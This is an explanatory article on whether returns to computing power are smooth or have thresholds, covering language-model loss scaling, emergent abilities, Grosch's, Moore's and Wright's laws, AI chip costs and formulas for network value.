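# Smooth scaling laws and thresholds in the returns to computing power

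## What counts as smooth returns and what counts as a threshold

The returns to computing power are the improvement in a result that comes from using more computation, such as a stronger chess program, a more accurate weather forecast or a language model that predicts text better. Researchers usually measure computation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Sometimes every increase in compute improves the result a little, and sometimes the result barely changes until compute passes a critical amount, then jumps.

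Forecasters need to know whether returns are smooth or have a threshold, because ten points on a smooth curve allow a fair guess at the eleventh, but ten points on a flat line give no hint of a jump just beyond them. In AI, the distinction matters partly for safety. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, doubt that the jumps reported in language models are what they seem, but they describe the worry that a larger model might one day acquire a dangerous ability without warning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by a single quantity, the loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Such standards would give poor warning if dangerous abilities could jump while the loss fell smoothly. The distinction also affects decisions about spending.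 *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a forum post, points out that slow returns would matter much less if a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, though its writer admits to not knowing whether the world works that way.

### Curves and axes

A logarithmic axis spaces numbers by ratio, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Charts of compute usually need one because the amounts span many powers of ten. The same trend can look impressive or feeble depending on which axis is logarithmic.

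| Relation | Formula | On ordinary axes | Straight line when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth over time | y = k × b^t | sweeps upwards ever faster | only the y axis is logarithmic |
| Power law | y = k × x^a | for a between 0 and 1, rises and flattens; for negative a, falls and flattens | both axes are logarithmic |
| Logarithmic returns | y = k + a × log x | rises quickly, then ever more slowly | only the x axis is logarithmic |
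| S-shaped curve | y = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − m))) | slow, then fast, then slow again towards a ceiling | never, though the middle stretch looks nearly straight |

A power law has the form y = k × x^a, where a is the scaling exponent. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^a, whatever the starting value of x. Power laws are easy to confuse with exponential growth, in which the variable is in the exponent rather than the base, and each further year multiplies y by the same factor b. Taking logarithms of both sides of the power law gives log y = log k + a × log x, so the scaling exponent is the slope of the line on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

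The meaning of a straight line therefore depends on the chart's axes. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares two charts. One shows Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, with a logarithmic vertical axis that makes exponential progress look linear. The other is OpenAI's chart for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

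Scores with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, must level off eventually, so they often follow an S-shaped curve. In the formula above, s sets the steepness, and the climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 4.4/s units of x. If x counts powers of ten of compute, the climb takes four powers of ten when s = 1.1, a gradual rise, and less than half of one when s = 11. In the steeper case, if the available models are ten times apart in compute, one may score near zero and the next near 100 percent, and the chart alone cannot show whether a steep slope or a real break lies between them.

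### Loss, with a worked example

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Model size is the number of parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines a benchmark as a chosen set of questions and answers that serves as an objective test of performance.

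Loss measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent, 1.39 for 25 percent, and 3.0 for 5 percent. The loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens of a test text. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score zero. Raschka notes that loss does not measure success at tasks.

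Now suppose loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, an exponent close to those researchers have fitted to real language models. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. From a starting loss of 2.00, ten times the compute lowers the loss to 1.78, a hundred times to 1.59 and a thousand times to 1.42. The gains shrink from 0.22 to 0.19 to 0.17, while the extra compute needed for each one grows tenfold. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. These returns are smooth, because nothing special happens at any particular amount of compute, and they are diminishing, because each extra FLOP reduces the loss by less than the one before.

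The 11 percent reduction in loss, from 2.00 to 1.78, raises the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token from 13.5 percent to about 17 percent. These figures don't show whether the better model can do something that the worse one cannot.

### Three kinds of threshold

A metric threshold is a jump that comes from the scoring, while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. For example, if the pass mark for an exam is 50, a rise from 49 to 51 turns a fail into a pass.

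All-or-nothing tasks with many steps have this property. If each of L steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^L. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*, a newsletter article, borrows an example from chipmaking, where a wafer passes through hundreds or thousands of successive operations. With 1,000 steps, the formula implies that 0.004 percent of the output survives if each step is 99 percent reliable, 36.8 percent at 99.9 percent reliability, and about 90 percent at 99.99 percent. The error rate per step falls steadily, by a factor of ten each time, but the surviving output rises from almost none to nearly all.

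Such a jump is real in practical terms. One ruined layer makes a chip scrap, however good the other layers are, and the plant's owner cares about the difference between 37 and 90. But someone can see the jump coming by tracking errors per step, which isn't possible by counting only finished chips.

A phase transition is an abrupt change in how the system itself behaves when an input passes a critical value. Water that cools by one degree an hour stays liquid until it reaches its freezing point and then turns to ice.

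A system of limited size rarely has a perfectly sharp break. The definition of a phase transition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, allows for this. Every finite system may have a smooth curve, provided that the curves approach a limit that changes sharply at some critical point. Claiming a phase transition therefore means claiming that the change becomes more abrupt across a series of systems as they grow.

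A feedback threshold is the point past which growth sustains or accelerates itself because output feeds back into input. A fire passes this point when it gives off enough heat to dry and light the next log. A network's critical mass, the number of users it needs to grow by itself, is another such threshold.

*Sticky switches*, a chapter on gene circuits, contains a very small mathematical case: a protein that stimulates its own production. In convenient units, and with one particular choice for the strength of the response, its concentration x changes at the rate

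dx/dt = βx² / (1 + x²) − x

The first term is production, which never exceeds β, and the second is decay. Without protein there is no production, so x = 0 is always a resting state. Production and decay also balance wherever x² − βx + 1 = 0, which has real solutions only if β is at least 2. For β = 2.5, the solutions are x = 0.5 and x = 2. If a dose raises the concentration to 0.4, it decays to zero, but if a dose raises it to 0.6, it climbs to 2 and stays there after the dosing ends.

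### Evidence that separates them

Zhao advises writing down which input is growing and how the score works before any test, since both are part of the claim. After that, five kinds of evidence help.

The easiest test in principle is to measure performance at more closely spaced inputs. When Schaeffer and colleagues examined the GPT-3 family of language models, users could query four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last gap is a factor of 26, wide enough for a whole S-shaped curve to go unseen. If measurements inside the gap show a gradual rise, the apparent jump was due to sparse sampling.

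A change that stays steep is harder to judge. Physicists have a method for such cases, which Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied to small neural networks in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. The networks learned to add on a clock dial with p hours, where p is a prime number. The input was the share of all possible sums used in training, so the study tested data rather than compute. Bi and colleagues ran every setting 50 times and tracked how far each network's internal activity had concentrated in a few directions, a sign that it had learned the problem's structure instead of memorising answers. On a first grid of 13 primes, the change was steeper for larger dials, and the curves of a statistic of run-to-run variation crossed at nearly the same training share for every prime. A second grid, with six larger primes and closer spacing, narrowed the spread of those crossings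 from 0.057 to 0.019. The peak in the variation also kept growing with p, whereas in a gradual change it would level off. These results are decent evidence for a phase transition in one small, artificial task, and much stronger than the single steep curve at one size that most claims of this sort rest on, although the type of transition remains unresolved.

The direct way to test for a metric threshold is to score the same outputs with another metric. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing marks with scores that give partial credit, and the jumps in several tasks became gradual improvements. They also added test questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. Changing the metric does not always remove the threshold, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024)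 reports that on two multiple-choice benchmarks, performance began to improve below a certain loss whether it was scored by accuracy, the probability of the right choice or a squared-error measure. Combining easy and hard questions can also mislead. Zhao notes that if scores on the easy questions slip while scores on the hard ones rise, the total may stay flat and then rise sharply. Scoring the questions separately by difficulty reveals this.

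Repeated training runs are expensive, and almost nobody does them for large models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The task was to add numbers longer than any seen in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle the longer sums and one that had not. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common outcome flipped abruptly from failure to success. The two clusters remained under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method cannot explain them. A researcher with one run per size would have seen a jump and assumed that size alone determined where it occurred, when chance also played a part. Successful runs did first appear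 abruptly, once the networks reached a certain minimum depth or width, at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded.

The remaining test is to withdraw the input and see whether the system stays changed. The protein in the equation above passes this test, and so does the fire once the match is out. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* similarly switches on its machinery for digesting lactose above one concentration of a chemical signal and switches it off only below a lower one. Ice, by contrast, melts when the cold is removed. The test is imperfect, since water can also stay liquid somewhat below its freezing point. It is also easy to misapply to AI. A trained model keeps its skills after the training compute stops, but only because its parameters store them. Evidence of a feedback threshold would be progress that continued or sped up while outside inputs, such as money and human researchers,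 stayed fixed.

### A time axis and a compute axis

Many charts of AI progress plot it against time, which doesn't directly show how it depends on compute. Kearns plots data in which the compute behind leading training runs grew tenfold every five years before the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, and tenfold every 1.2 years after it. At those rates, the power law with exponent −0.05 gives a loss that falls by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 9 percent a year in the second. The curve therefore bends sharply in 2017 when plotted against time, although the same losses plotted against compute form a single straight line on logarithmic axes.

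People can also make the opposite mistake and read a large increase in compute spending as a few months of progress. OpenAI's o3 followed o1 within months and raised the best result on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, from 32 to 88 percent. Forethought points out that o3 in its most expensive setting used over 1,000 times as much compute per task as o1 in its cheapest. At the historical rate, with costs falling about fourfold a year, closing a gap that large takes about five years. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark. The two models never ran at the same cost, so the chart did not compare them like for like.

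OpenAI's loss figures from November 2026 need the same caution. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures by release date. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Raschka wrote that he would still love to see the same plot against training FLOP. Without it, we can't tell whether the faster fall came from larger training runs, better use of each FLOP, or both. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

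The research group Epoch AI had the same difficulty explaining an earlier speed-up in benchmark scores. According to *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, developers began to use more compute to produce answers, to train more heavily by trial and reward, and to have models write out their reasoning, all within a few months of one another, so the date of the speed-up is not enough to identify its cause. Progress did not speed up on one of Epoch AI's four measures, a set of programming tasks that allowed five attempts and no outside tools.

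## Grosch's law, Moore's law and the price of computing

How much compute a researcher can use depends on the price of a calculation. Three old rules describe that price with curves, each with a different quantity on the horizontal axis. Grosch's law relates a computer's speed to its price at a given moment, Moore's law relates progress to time, and Wright's law relates a product's cost to the total number of units made so far. All three curves are smooth, so any break in the record is a departure from them.

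### Economies of scale in early computers

In 1953 the computer scientist Herb Grosch compared the cost of a multiplication on different machines. On a desk calculator it had once cost a cent and by then cost about four, while a large electronic computer could do a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems*, a blog post, reproduces the passage in which he drew a general rule from this: a machine has to be a hundred times as fast to make each calculation ten times as cheap. As a formula, performance P, in operations per second, rises with the square of cost C:

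P = k × C²

The cost of one operation is C / P, or 1 / (k × C), so a machine at twice the price works four times as fast and does each calculation at half the cost. The scaling exponent is 2. An exponent of 1 would mean constant returns, with the same amount of calculation per dollar on every machine, and any exponent above 1 means economies of scale. If Grosch was right, organisations should have pooled their money and shared the largest computer they could afford.

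Grosch had little evidence for his law. In *Grosch's Law Revisited*, a later column in Computerwoche, he recalled drawing his line on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950, through points that ran from logarithm tables and desk calculators to ENIAC, an early electronic computer. He admitted that the costs of the one-off machines were wild guesses. He also conceded that the industry had used the law to set prices, which made it partly self-fulfilling. If a company charges by the square rule, its prices will fit the rule whatever its costs are. This is a problem for every later test, because reliable figures for what these machines cost to build are lacking, and researchers had to use what customers paid.

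Kenneth Knight tested Grosch's law in the 1960s on 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963 and another 63 from 1963 to 1967. He combined about 30 characteristics of each machine into one speed for typical commercial work and another for typical scientific work, then compared these speeds with rental prices. For the machines of 1950 to 1961 he got exponents of 2.18 for commercial work and 1.92 for scientific work, close to Grosch's 2. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* refits the same data with modern software and gets 2.38 and 3.56. The scientific exponent is so far from Knight's that the blogger suspects a mistake, either his own or Knight's. For the machines of 1963 to 1967, Knight got 2.5 and 3.1. All of these exponents are well above 1, so the economies of scale look real, at least in rental prices, but the exact value of 2 looks like a coincidence.

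Knight's data also show that computing became cheaper over time, separately from economies of scale. Between 1953 and 1961, a dollar rented about 15 percent more time each year on a machine of any given speed. This improvement shifts the whole line, whose slope at any one date reflects economies of scale.

By the 1980s buyers could choose among microcomputers, minicomputers, mainframes and supercomputers, and studies of Grosch's law began to disagree. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, found that the law seemed to hold within groups of machines of similar size and power but not between groups. A reply the following year, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, reported different slopes for different classes of computer. Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, found constant returns to scale.

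These results could all be true of the same machines, because pooling different classes changes the fitted slope. Take four invented computers:

| Machine | Price | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Minicomputer A | $10,000 | 1 million |
| Minicomputer B | $20,000 | 4 million |
| Mainframe A | $1 million | 100 million |
| Mainframe B | $2 million | 400 million |

Within each class, doubling the price quadruples the speed. Between the classes, a hundred times the price buys only a hundred times the speed, because the small machines use a cheaper technology. A straight line fitted to all four machines on logarithmic axes has a slope of 1.02, which looks like constant returns. The slope within a class is the relevant one for a firm that has to choose between two mainframes, but the slope between classes is relevant if the firm could buy a hundred minicomputers instead and split its work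 among them. For a firm with that option, Mendelson's finding removes the main argument for one big central machine.

Pooling machines of different ages can produce the opposite error. Suppose speed is proportional to price in any one year, and a dollar buys ten times as much speed a decade later. A new $1 million machine then costs ten times as much as a $100,000 machine from a decade earlier and runs a hundred times as fast. The exponent comes out at exactly 2 without any economies of scale. Grosch's own points mixed technologies of very different ages, so this effect may partly explain the slope of his line.

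Nobody really settled the debate. Shape of Code notes that sparse data, noise and the choice of regression method caused problems in the later studies, and by the early 1990s cheap microprocessors had replaced the mainframes and minicomputers that the debate was about.

### Two laws that fit the same data

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2017) calculates the cost of a transistor by multiplying the cost of processing a unit area of silicon by the area one transistor takes up. Each new generation of manufacturing technology shrank the smallest feature on a chip by 30 percent, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The processing cost per unit area stayed roughly the same over the long run,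 because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, so each generation roughly halved the cost of a transistor. With a new generation every three years, as was usual until the mid-1990s, the cost falls by 21 percent a year, and with one every two years it falls by almost 30 percent.

Researchers who study other technologies use "Moore's law" more loosely, for any cost that falls exponentially with time. The main alternative is Wright's law, which dates from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of the cost of building aeroplanes. It is a power law in which cost falls as cumulative production grows, and the usual explanation is that people learn by doing. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better ways to manufacture a fixed design. Computer designs keep changing, so applying his law to computers extends it well beyond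 the case he considered.

The two laws have very different implications. If Moore's law is the true one, progress comes with time whatever anyone does, but if Wright's is, a government can speed it up by placing large orders. Yet the data usually can't separate them, for a reason that Sahal first gave. Suppose that cost c falls exponentially at rate m while cumulative production x grows exponentially at rate g:

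c = c₀ × e^(−mt)

x = x₀ × e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(x / x₀) / g. Substituting this into the first gives

c = c₀ × (x / x₀)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with the exponent −m/g. For example, if cost falls by 20 percent a year and cumulative production grows by 50 percent a year, the exponent is −0.55, and every doubling of production cuts the cost by about 32 percent. Both descriptions fit every data point equally well.

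Wright's law and Moore's law predict different costs only when production stops growing exponentially. If the industry in this example held its annual output at the present level, cumulative production would reach only about 4.3 times today's total in ten years. The cost would then be 45 percent of today's under Wright's law and 11 percent under Moore's law.

### How large the forecast errors are

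Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each past date, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data alone and checked the forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the fitted exponents for Wright's law were close to those given by Sahal's formula. A third formula, which relates cost to annual production and so to economies of scale alone, did worse over short horizons, which is some evidence that accumulated experience matters as well as the scale of production. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the forecast errors of Moore's and Wright's laws usually had the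 same sign and a similar size, and Wright's law was again only slightly better.

The forecast errors are large. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the error, measured in logarithms, started high and grew by about 0.025 with each additional year ahead. For example, using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The choice of law hardly matters by comparison, since the errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

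Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out where such errors come from. In their version of Moore's law, the logarithm of cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. The shocks are permanent, because each year's cost starts from wherever the last year's ended. If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead, in units of the variance of the shocks, is

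(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

Transistor costs in Farmer and Lafond's data fell by 39 percent a year, with shocks of about 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. For a ten-year forecast based on five years of data, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 6. Thirty years of data would reduce it to a factor of 2.5. Over the same ten years, the cost falls by a factor of about 150, so it is safe to predict that the cost will fall, even though how far is uncertain. Real errors are somewhat larger because the formula ignores the tendency of good years to follow good years.

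Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. Their results therefore can't be used to predict whether a young technology will improve at all. Among the remaining 53, the annual fall in costs ranged from about 1 percent to 57 percent for DNA sequencing, and technologies that improved faster tended to do so more erratically. Several also changed trend abruptly. The model has no term for such breaks, but Farmer and Lafond tested its forecasts on data that contained them and concluded that they were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless.

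### Breaks in the trend

Until around 2004, chips followed Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard of IBM. A chip's power consumption depended on its area and not on the number of transistors in it, so manufacturers could double the transistors without making the chip run hotter. When this relationship broke down, heat limited the clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. Designers then turned to putting several processors, or cores, on each chip.

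How much progress slowed after 2005 depends on the measure. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used industry tests that measure both how quickly a computer finishes one task and how many tasks it completes in a given time (its throughput). Single-task speed grew more slowly after 2005, but throughput kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015, because several cores can work on many tasks at once. The fall in the cost of computing also slowed only after the mid-2010s. These dates are approximate, because Coyle and Hampton set the possible turning points at 2005 and 2015 before fitting their curves. Throughput is the more relevant measure for AI, since training a neural network consists largely of calculations that can run in parallel.

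Flamm found a later slowdown in manufacturing. Intel introduced a new generation of chip technology about every two years until 2014, but by 2017 the gap was approaching four years. Even if each generation still halved the cost of a transistor, that cost would fall by only 16 percent a year on a four-year cycle. The gains from each generation had also shrunk. By Intel's account, the area per transistor fell by about 38 percent with each generation, and the next move to larger wafers, expected around 2012, never came. Prices of memory chips, contract-made chips and Intel's processors all pointed to a slowdown, although Flamm also reviews contrary evidence, mainly about Intel's processors.

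The cycle had shortened earlier, from three years to two in the mid-1990s, after the industry began to coordinate its suppliers through a shared technology roadmap. Moore's law thus depended on organisation as well as physics. A plot of progress against time does not show the growing research effort that chipmakers needed to maintain the trend.

Much larger accelerations appear over longer periods. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when relays and then vacuum tubes replaced mechanical parts. Extrapolating from nineteenth-century adding machines would not have predicted this break. According to *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, every relevant measure of performance improves faster than exponentially over a long enough span, but the data are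 not yet sufficient to tell whether the best-fitting curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI forecasters have also looked for sudden leaps outside computing. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey last revised in 2020, measures a jump by how many extra years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts classed jumps of at least 10 years as substantial and those of at least 100 years as large, and its researchers judged which jumps clearly departed from a well-formed trend.

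Researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large, in 20 of the trends. Only ten events, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the atomic bomb, caused a jump that was both large and clear. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these counts are roughly an upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally.

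One problem with the criterion is that it depends on the curve the researcher assumes. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes grew exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they followed a hyperbola, which fits the earlier data on warships better. Counting in years also makes jumps much easier to find in slow trends. When growth is 1 percent a year, a ten-year jump requires a sudden improvement of only about 10 percent, but when growth is 49 percent a year, it requires a 54-fold improvement. A tenfold leap in such a fast-moving field would not count, even though it would be extraordinary for everyone in the field. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, did not count as a jump either, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

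Some of the ten great jumps came from smooth progress in another measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the record speed for crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes gradually gained speed and range, but they could not compete with ships for this record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Long-range missiles were an even clearer case. An unpowered projectile has to start at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one to do so was certain to break the record by a wide margin. Grace argues that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

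The atomic bomb was harder to foresee from past trends. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. They depend on a chain reaction that sustains itself only above a critical mass of material, so the bomb has a feedback threshold. Grace also lists newly discovered physics and the Manhattan Project's enormous budget as possible reasons for the size of the jump.

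### What a dollar buys in AI chips

AI chips have improved at roughly the historical rate for computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on them grew by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and the price of a given amount of calculation falls by 33 percent a year. That decline is between the 39 percent a year that Farmer and Lafond found for transistors and the 21 percent a year under Flamm's three-year cycle. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen faster, because better models also need less calculation.

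Performance per dollar grew unevenly, rising by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In the last quarter of 2024, a dollar spent on a Blackwell GB200 bought 1.9 times as much performance as one spent on the older H100. Performance per dollar jumps with each new generation, and the average over all purchases rises as customers switch. Twelve quarters with one main changeover is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but a longer comparison gives a similar result. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. Over nine years, that is again growth of about 49 percent a year.

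Other estimates can differ widely without any being wrong, because chips can store numbers in formats of different lengths. A number might take 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers need less work. Epoch AI notes in its database of more than 180 AI chips that developers have been moving to shorter formats. If an old chip did a trillion 32-bit operations per second and a new one does four trillion 8-bit operations, a plain count gives a fourfold gain. Epoch AI multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, which makes the two chips equal. Neither figure is right for every purpose. For example, a developer whose model trains equally well with 8-bit numbers does get four times as much done.

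The choice of price matters just as much. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes a high profit margin. It prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, because they build chips mostly for their own use and to rent out. Partly for this reason, Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Without a correction for inflation, the growth rate would be 45 percent. All of these figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach.

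Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sixteenfold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, so recent data are a poor test of whether time or production drives the improvement. A halt in that boom would be a better test, because performance per dollar would keep growing at the same rate under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's law.

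## The value of networks and of groups of machines

A computer is useful to its owner even if nobody else has one, but a telephone is useless until a second person has one. For a network, the input is the number of users, n, and the output is the network's total value to them. Several people have proposed formulas for this relation, all of them smooth. Yet some networks never attract many users while others grow very fast, so any threshold must come from something the formulas leave out.

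### Four formulas

Under Sarnoff's law, named after the American broadcaster David Sarnoff, the value of a broadcast network is proportional to n, its number of viewers. A television viewer gets the same programme whether a thousand other people are watching or a million, so each new viewer adds the same value.

Under Metcalfe's law, the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Each user can contact n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1) possible connections, or roughly n². If every connection is worth the same, value grows at that rate too. Bob Metcalfe co-invented Ethernet, a standard way to connect the computers in a building, and sold equipment for it. In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, Metcalfe (2006) recalls using the idea on a slide around 1980 to persuade customers to try larger networks.

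Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong*, rejected that last assumption, because most people care about a few contacts and hardly ever write to the rest. They assumed that contacts follow Zipf's law, a pattern familiar from word counts, in which the second item on a ranked list is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The value of the network to one user is then

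1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1) ≈ ln n + 0.58

and the value to all n users grows as n × ln n. With 999 contacts the sum is about 7.5, and the top ten contacts supply 2.9 of it. Two of the three had put forward their own estimate of network value a year earlier, in Odlyzko and Tilly's *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (2005).

The computer scientist David Reed estimated a network's value by counting the possible groups of users instead of the pairs. On a network that lets people form mailing lists or clubs, n users can form 2^n − n − 1 different groups of two or more. Ten users can form 1,013 groups and eleven can form 2,036, so by this count each new user roughly doubles the network's value. This is hard to believe for any but the smallest networks, because thirty people could form more than a billion groups but have time for only a few.

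| Law | Value grows as | What the users value | Effect of growing from 1,000 to 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff | n | the same broadcast for everyone | 10 times the value |
| Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly | n × ln n | contacts of steeply declining worth | 13 times |
| Metcalfe | n² | every contact equally | 100 times |
| Reed | 2^n | every possible group equally | about 10^2,709 times |

Briscoe and colleagues also argued that, if Metcalfe's law were true, any two networks should connect, whatever their sizes. If one has a million users and the other 10,000, each side gains the same 10 billion connections under Metcalfe's law. Under the n × ln n law, the small network's users gain about 4.6 times as much in total as the large network's users, which would explain why a large network might demand payment. Van Hove (2014) considers this argument against Metcalfe flawed. One obvious difficulty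 is that a large network could still refuse to connect despite equal gains, because opening itself to a small rival gives up an advantage in winning new customers.

Metcalfe replied that his law was "a vision thing", that it applied mostly to small networks, and that nobody had measured its constant. He wrote the law as V = A × N², where A is the value per connection, and suggested that A might fall once a network becomes large. If A falls in proportion to ln N / N, his formula becomes the same as his critics'. Both sides could therefore be right, since everyone in a small office may be worth reaching while most people in a network of millions are not.

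### The break-even size

The formula used for a network's value strongly affects how big the network must be to justify its cost. Suppose connecting each user costs 100. If each user gets a value of 0.1 from every other user, value per user in a network of n users is 0.1(n − 1), and the network breaks even at 1,001 users. If value per user is instead 10 × ln n, the network breaks even when ln n = 10, at about 22,000 users.

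| Cost per user | Break-even size if value per user is 0.1(n − 1) | Break-even size if value per user is 10 × ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 501 | about 148 |
| 100 | 1,001 | about 22,000 |
| 200 | 2,001 | about 485 million |

With equally valuable contacts, doubling the cost doubles the break-even size. With logarithmic value, doubling the cost squares it. The constants are invented, but the difference in sensitivity isn't, and it makes any break-even estimate for a logarithmic network close to worthless unless someone has measured cost and value precisely. (Under Reed's law, with a value of just 0.0001 per possible group and a cost of 100 per user, the network breaks even at 25 users.)

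Metcalfe used his version to link network growth to the falling price of hardware. The break-even size is N = C/A, where C is the cost per user. If Moore's law halves C every two years, the break-even size halves too. The first Ethernet card he sold cost $5,000 in 1980, and the price had fallen to $1,000 by 1982. If nothing else changed, a network then needed a fifth as many users to pay for itself.

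Metcalfe called this size the critical mass. It is where the smooth value curve crosses the cost line, and neither has a kink or a jump there.

### Facebook and Tencent

In 2006 Metcalfe challenged his critics to test their formula on real networks. In 2013 he tested his own square law by comparing Facebook's annual revenue with its monthly active users from 2004 to 2013, and found that it fitted well. Zhang, Liu and Xu (2015) added the Chinese company Tencent and found that, of the four laws, Metcalfe's fitted both companies best. Sarnoff's law fits better for Netflix, whose subscribers watch films and don't contact one another.

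These results count against Sarnoff's law for social networks, since revenue clearly grew faster than users. But they are only weak evidence that the extra users caused the extra revenue per user. Revenue and users both rose over time, which creates the problem Sahal found with Wright's law. If users grow by 40 percent a year and revenue by 96 percent, for any reason, revenue will be proportional to the square of the number of users, because 1.4² = 1.96. Better advertising software or the spread of smartphones could produce the same curve.

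Later figures point to such outside causes. Facebook's revenue rose from $7.87 billion in 2013 to $85.97 billion in 2020, while its monthly users rose from about 1.23 billion to 2.8 billion. The scaling exponent over those years is 2.9, closer to a cube law than a square law. Some of the revenue came from Instagram, whose users are not in that count, but an exponent that changes this much can't be a constant of the network. Revenue also includes only what the company collects, which may be a small and changing share of the service's value to its users.

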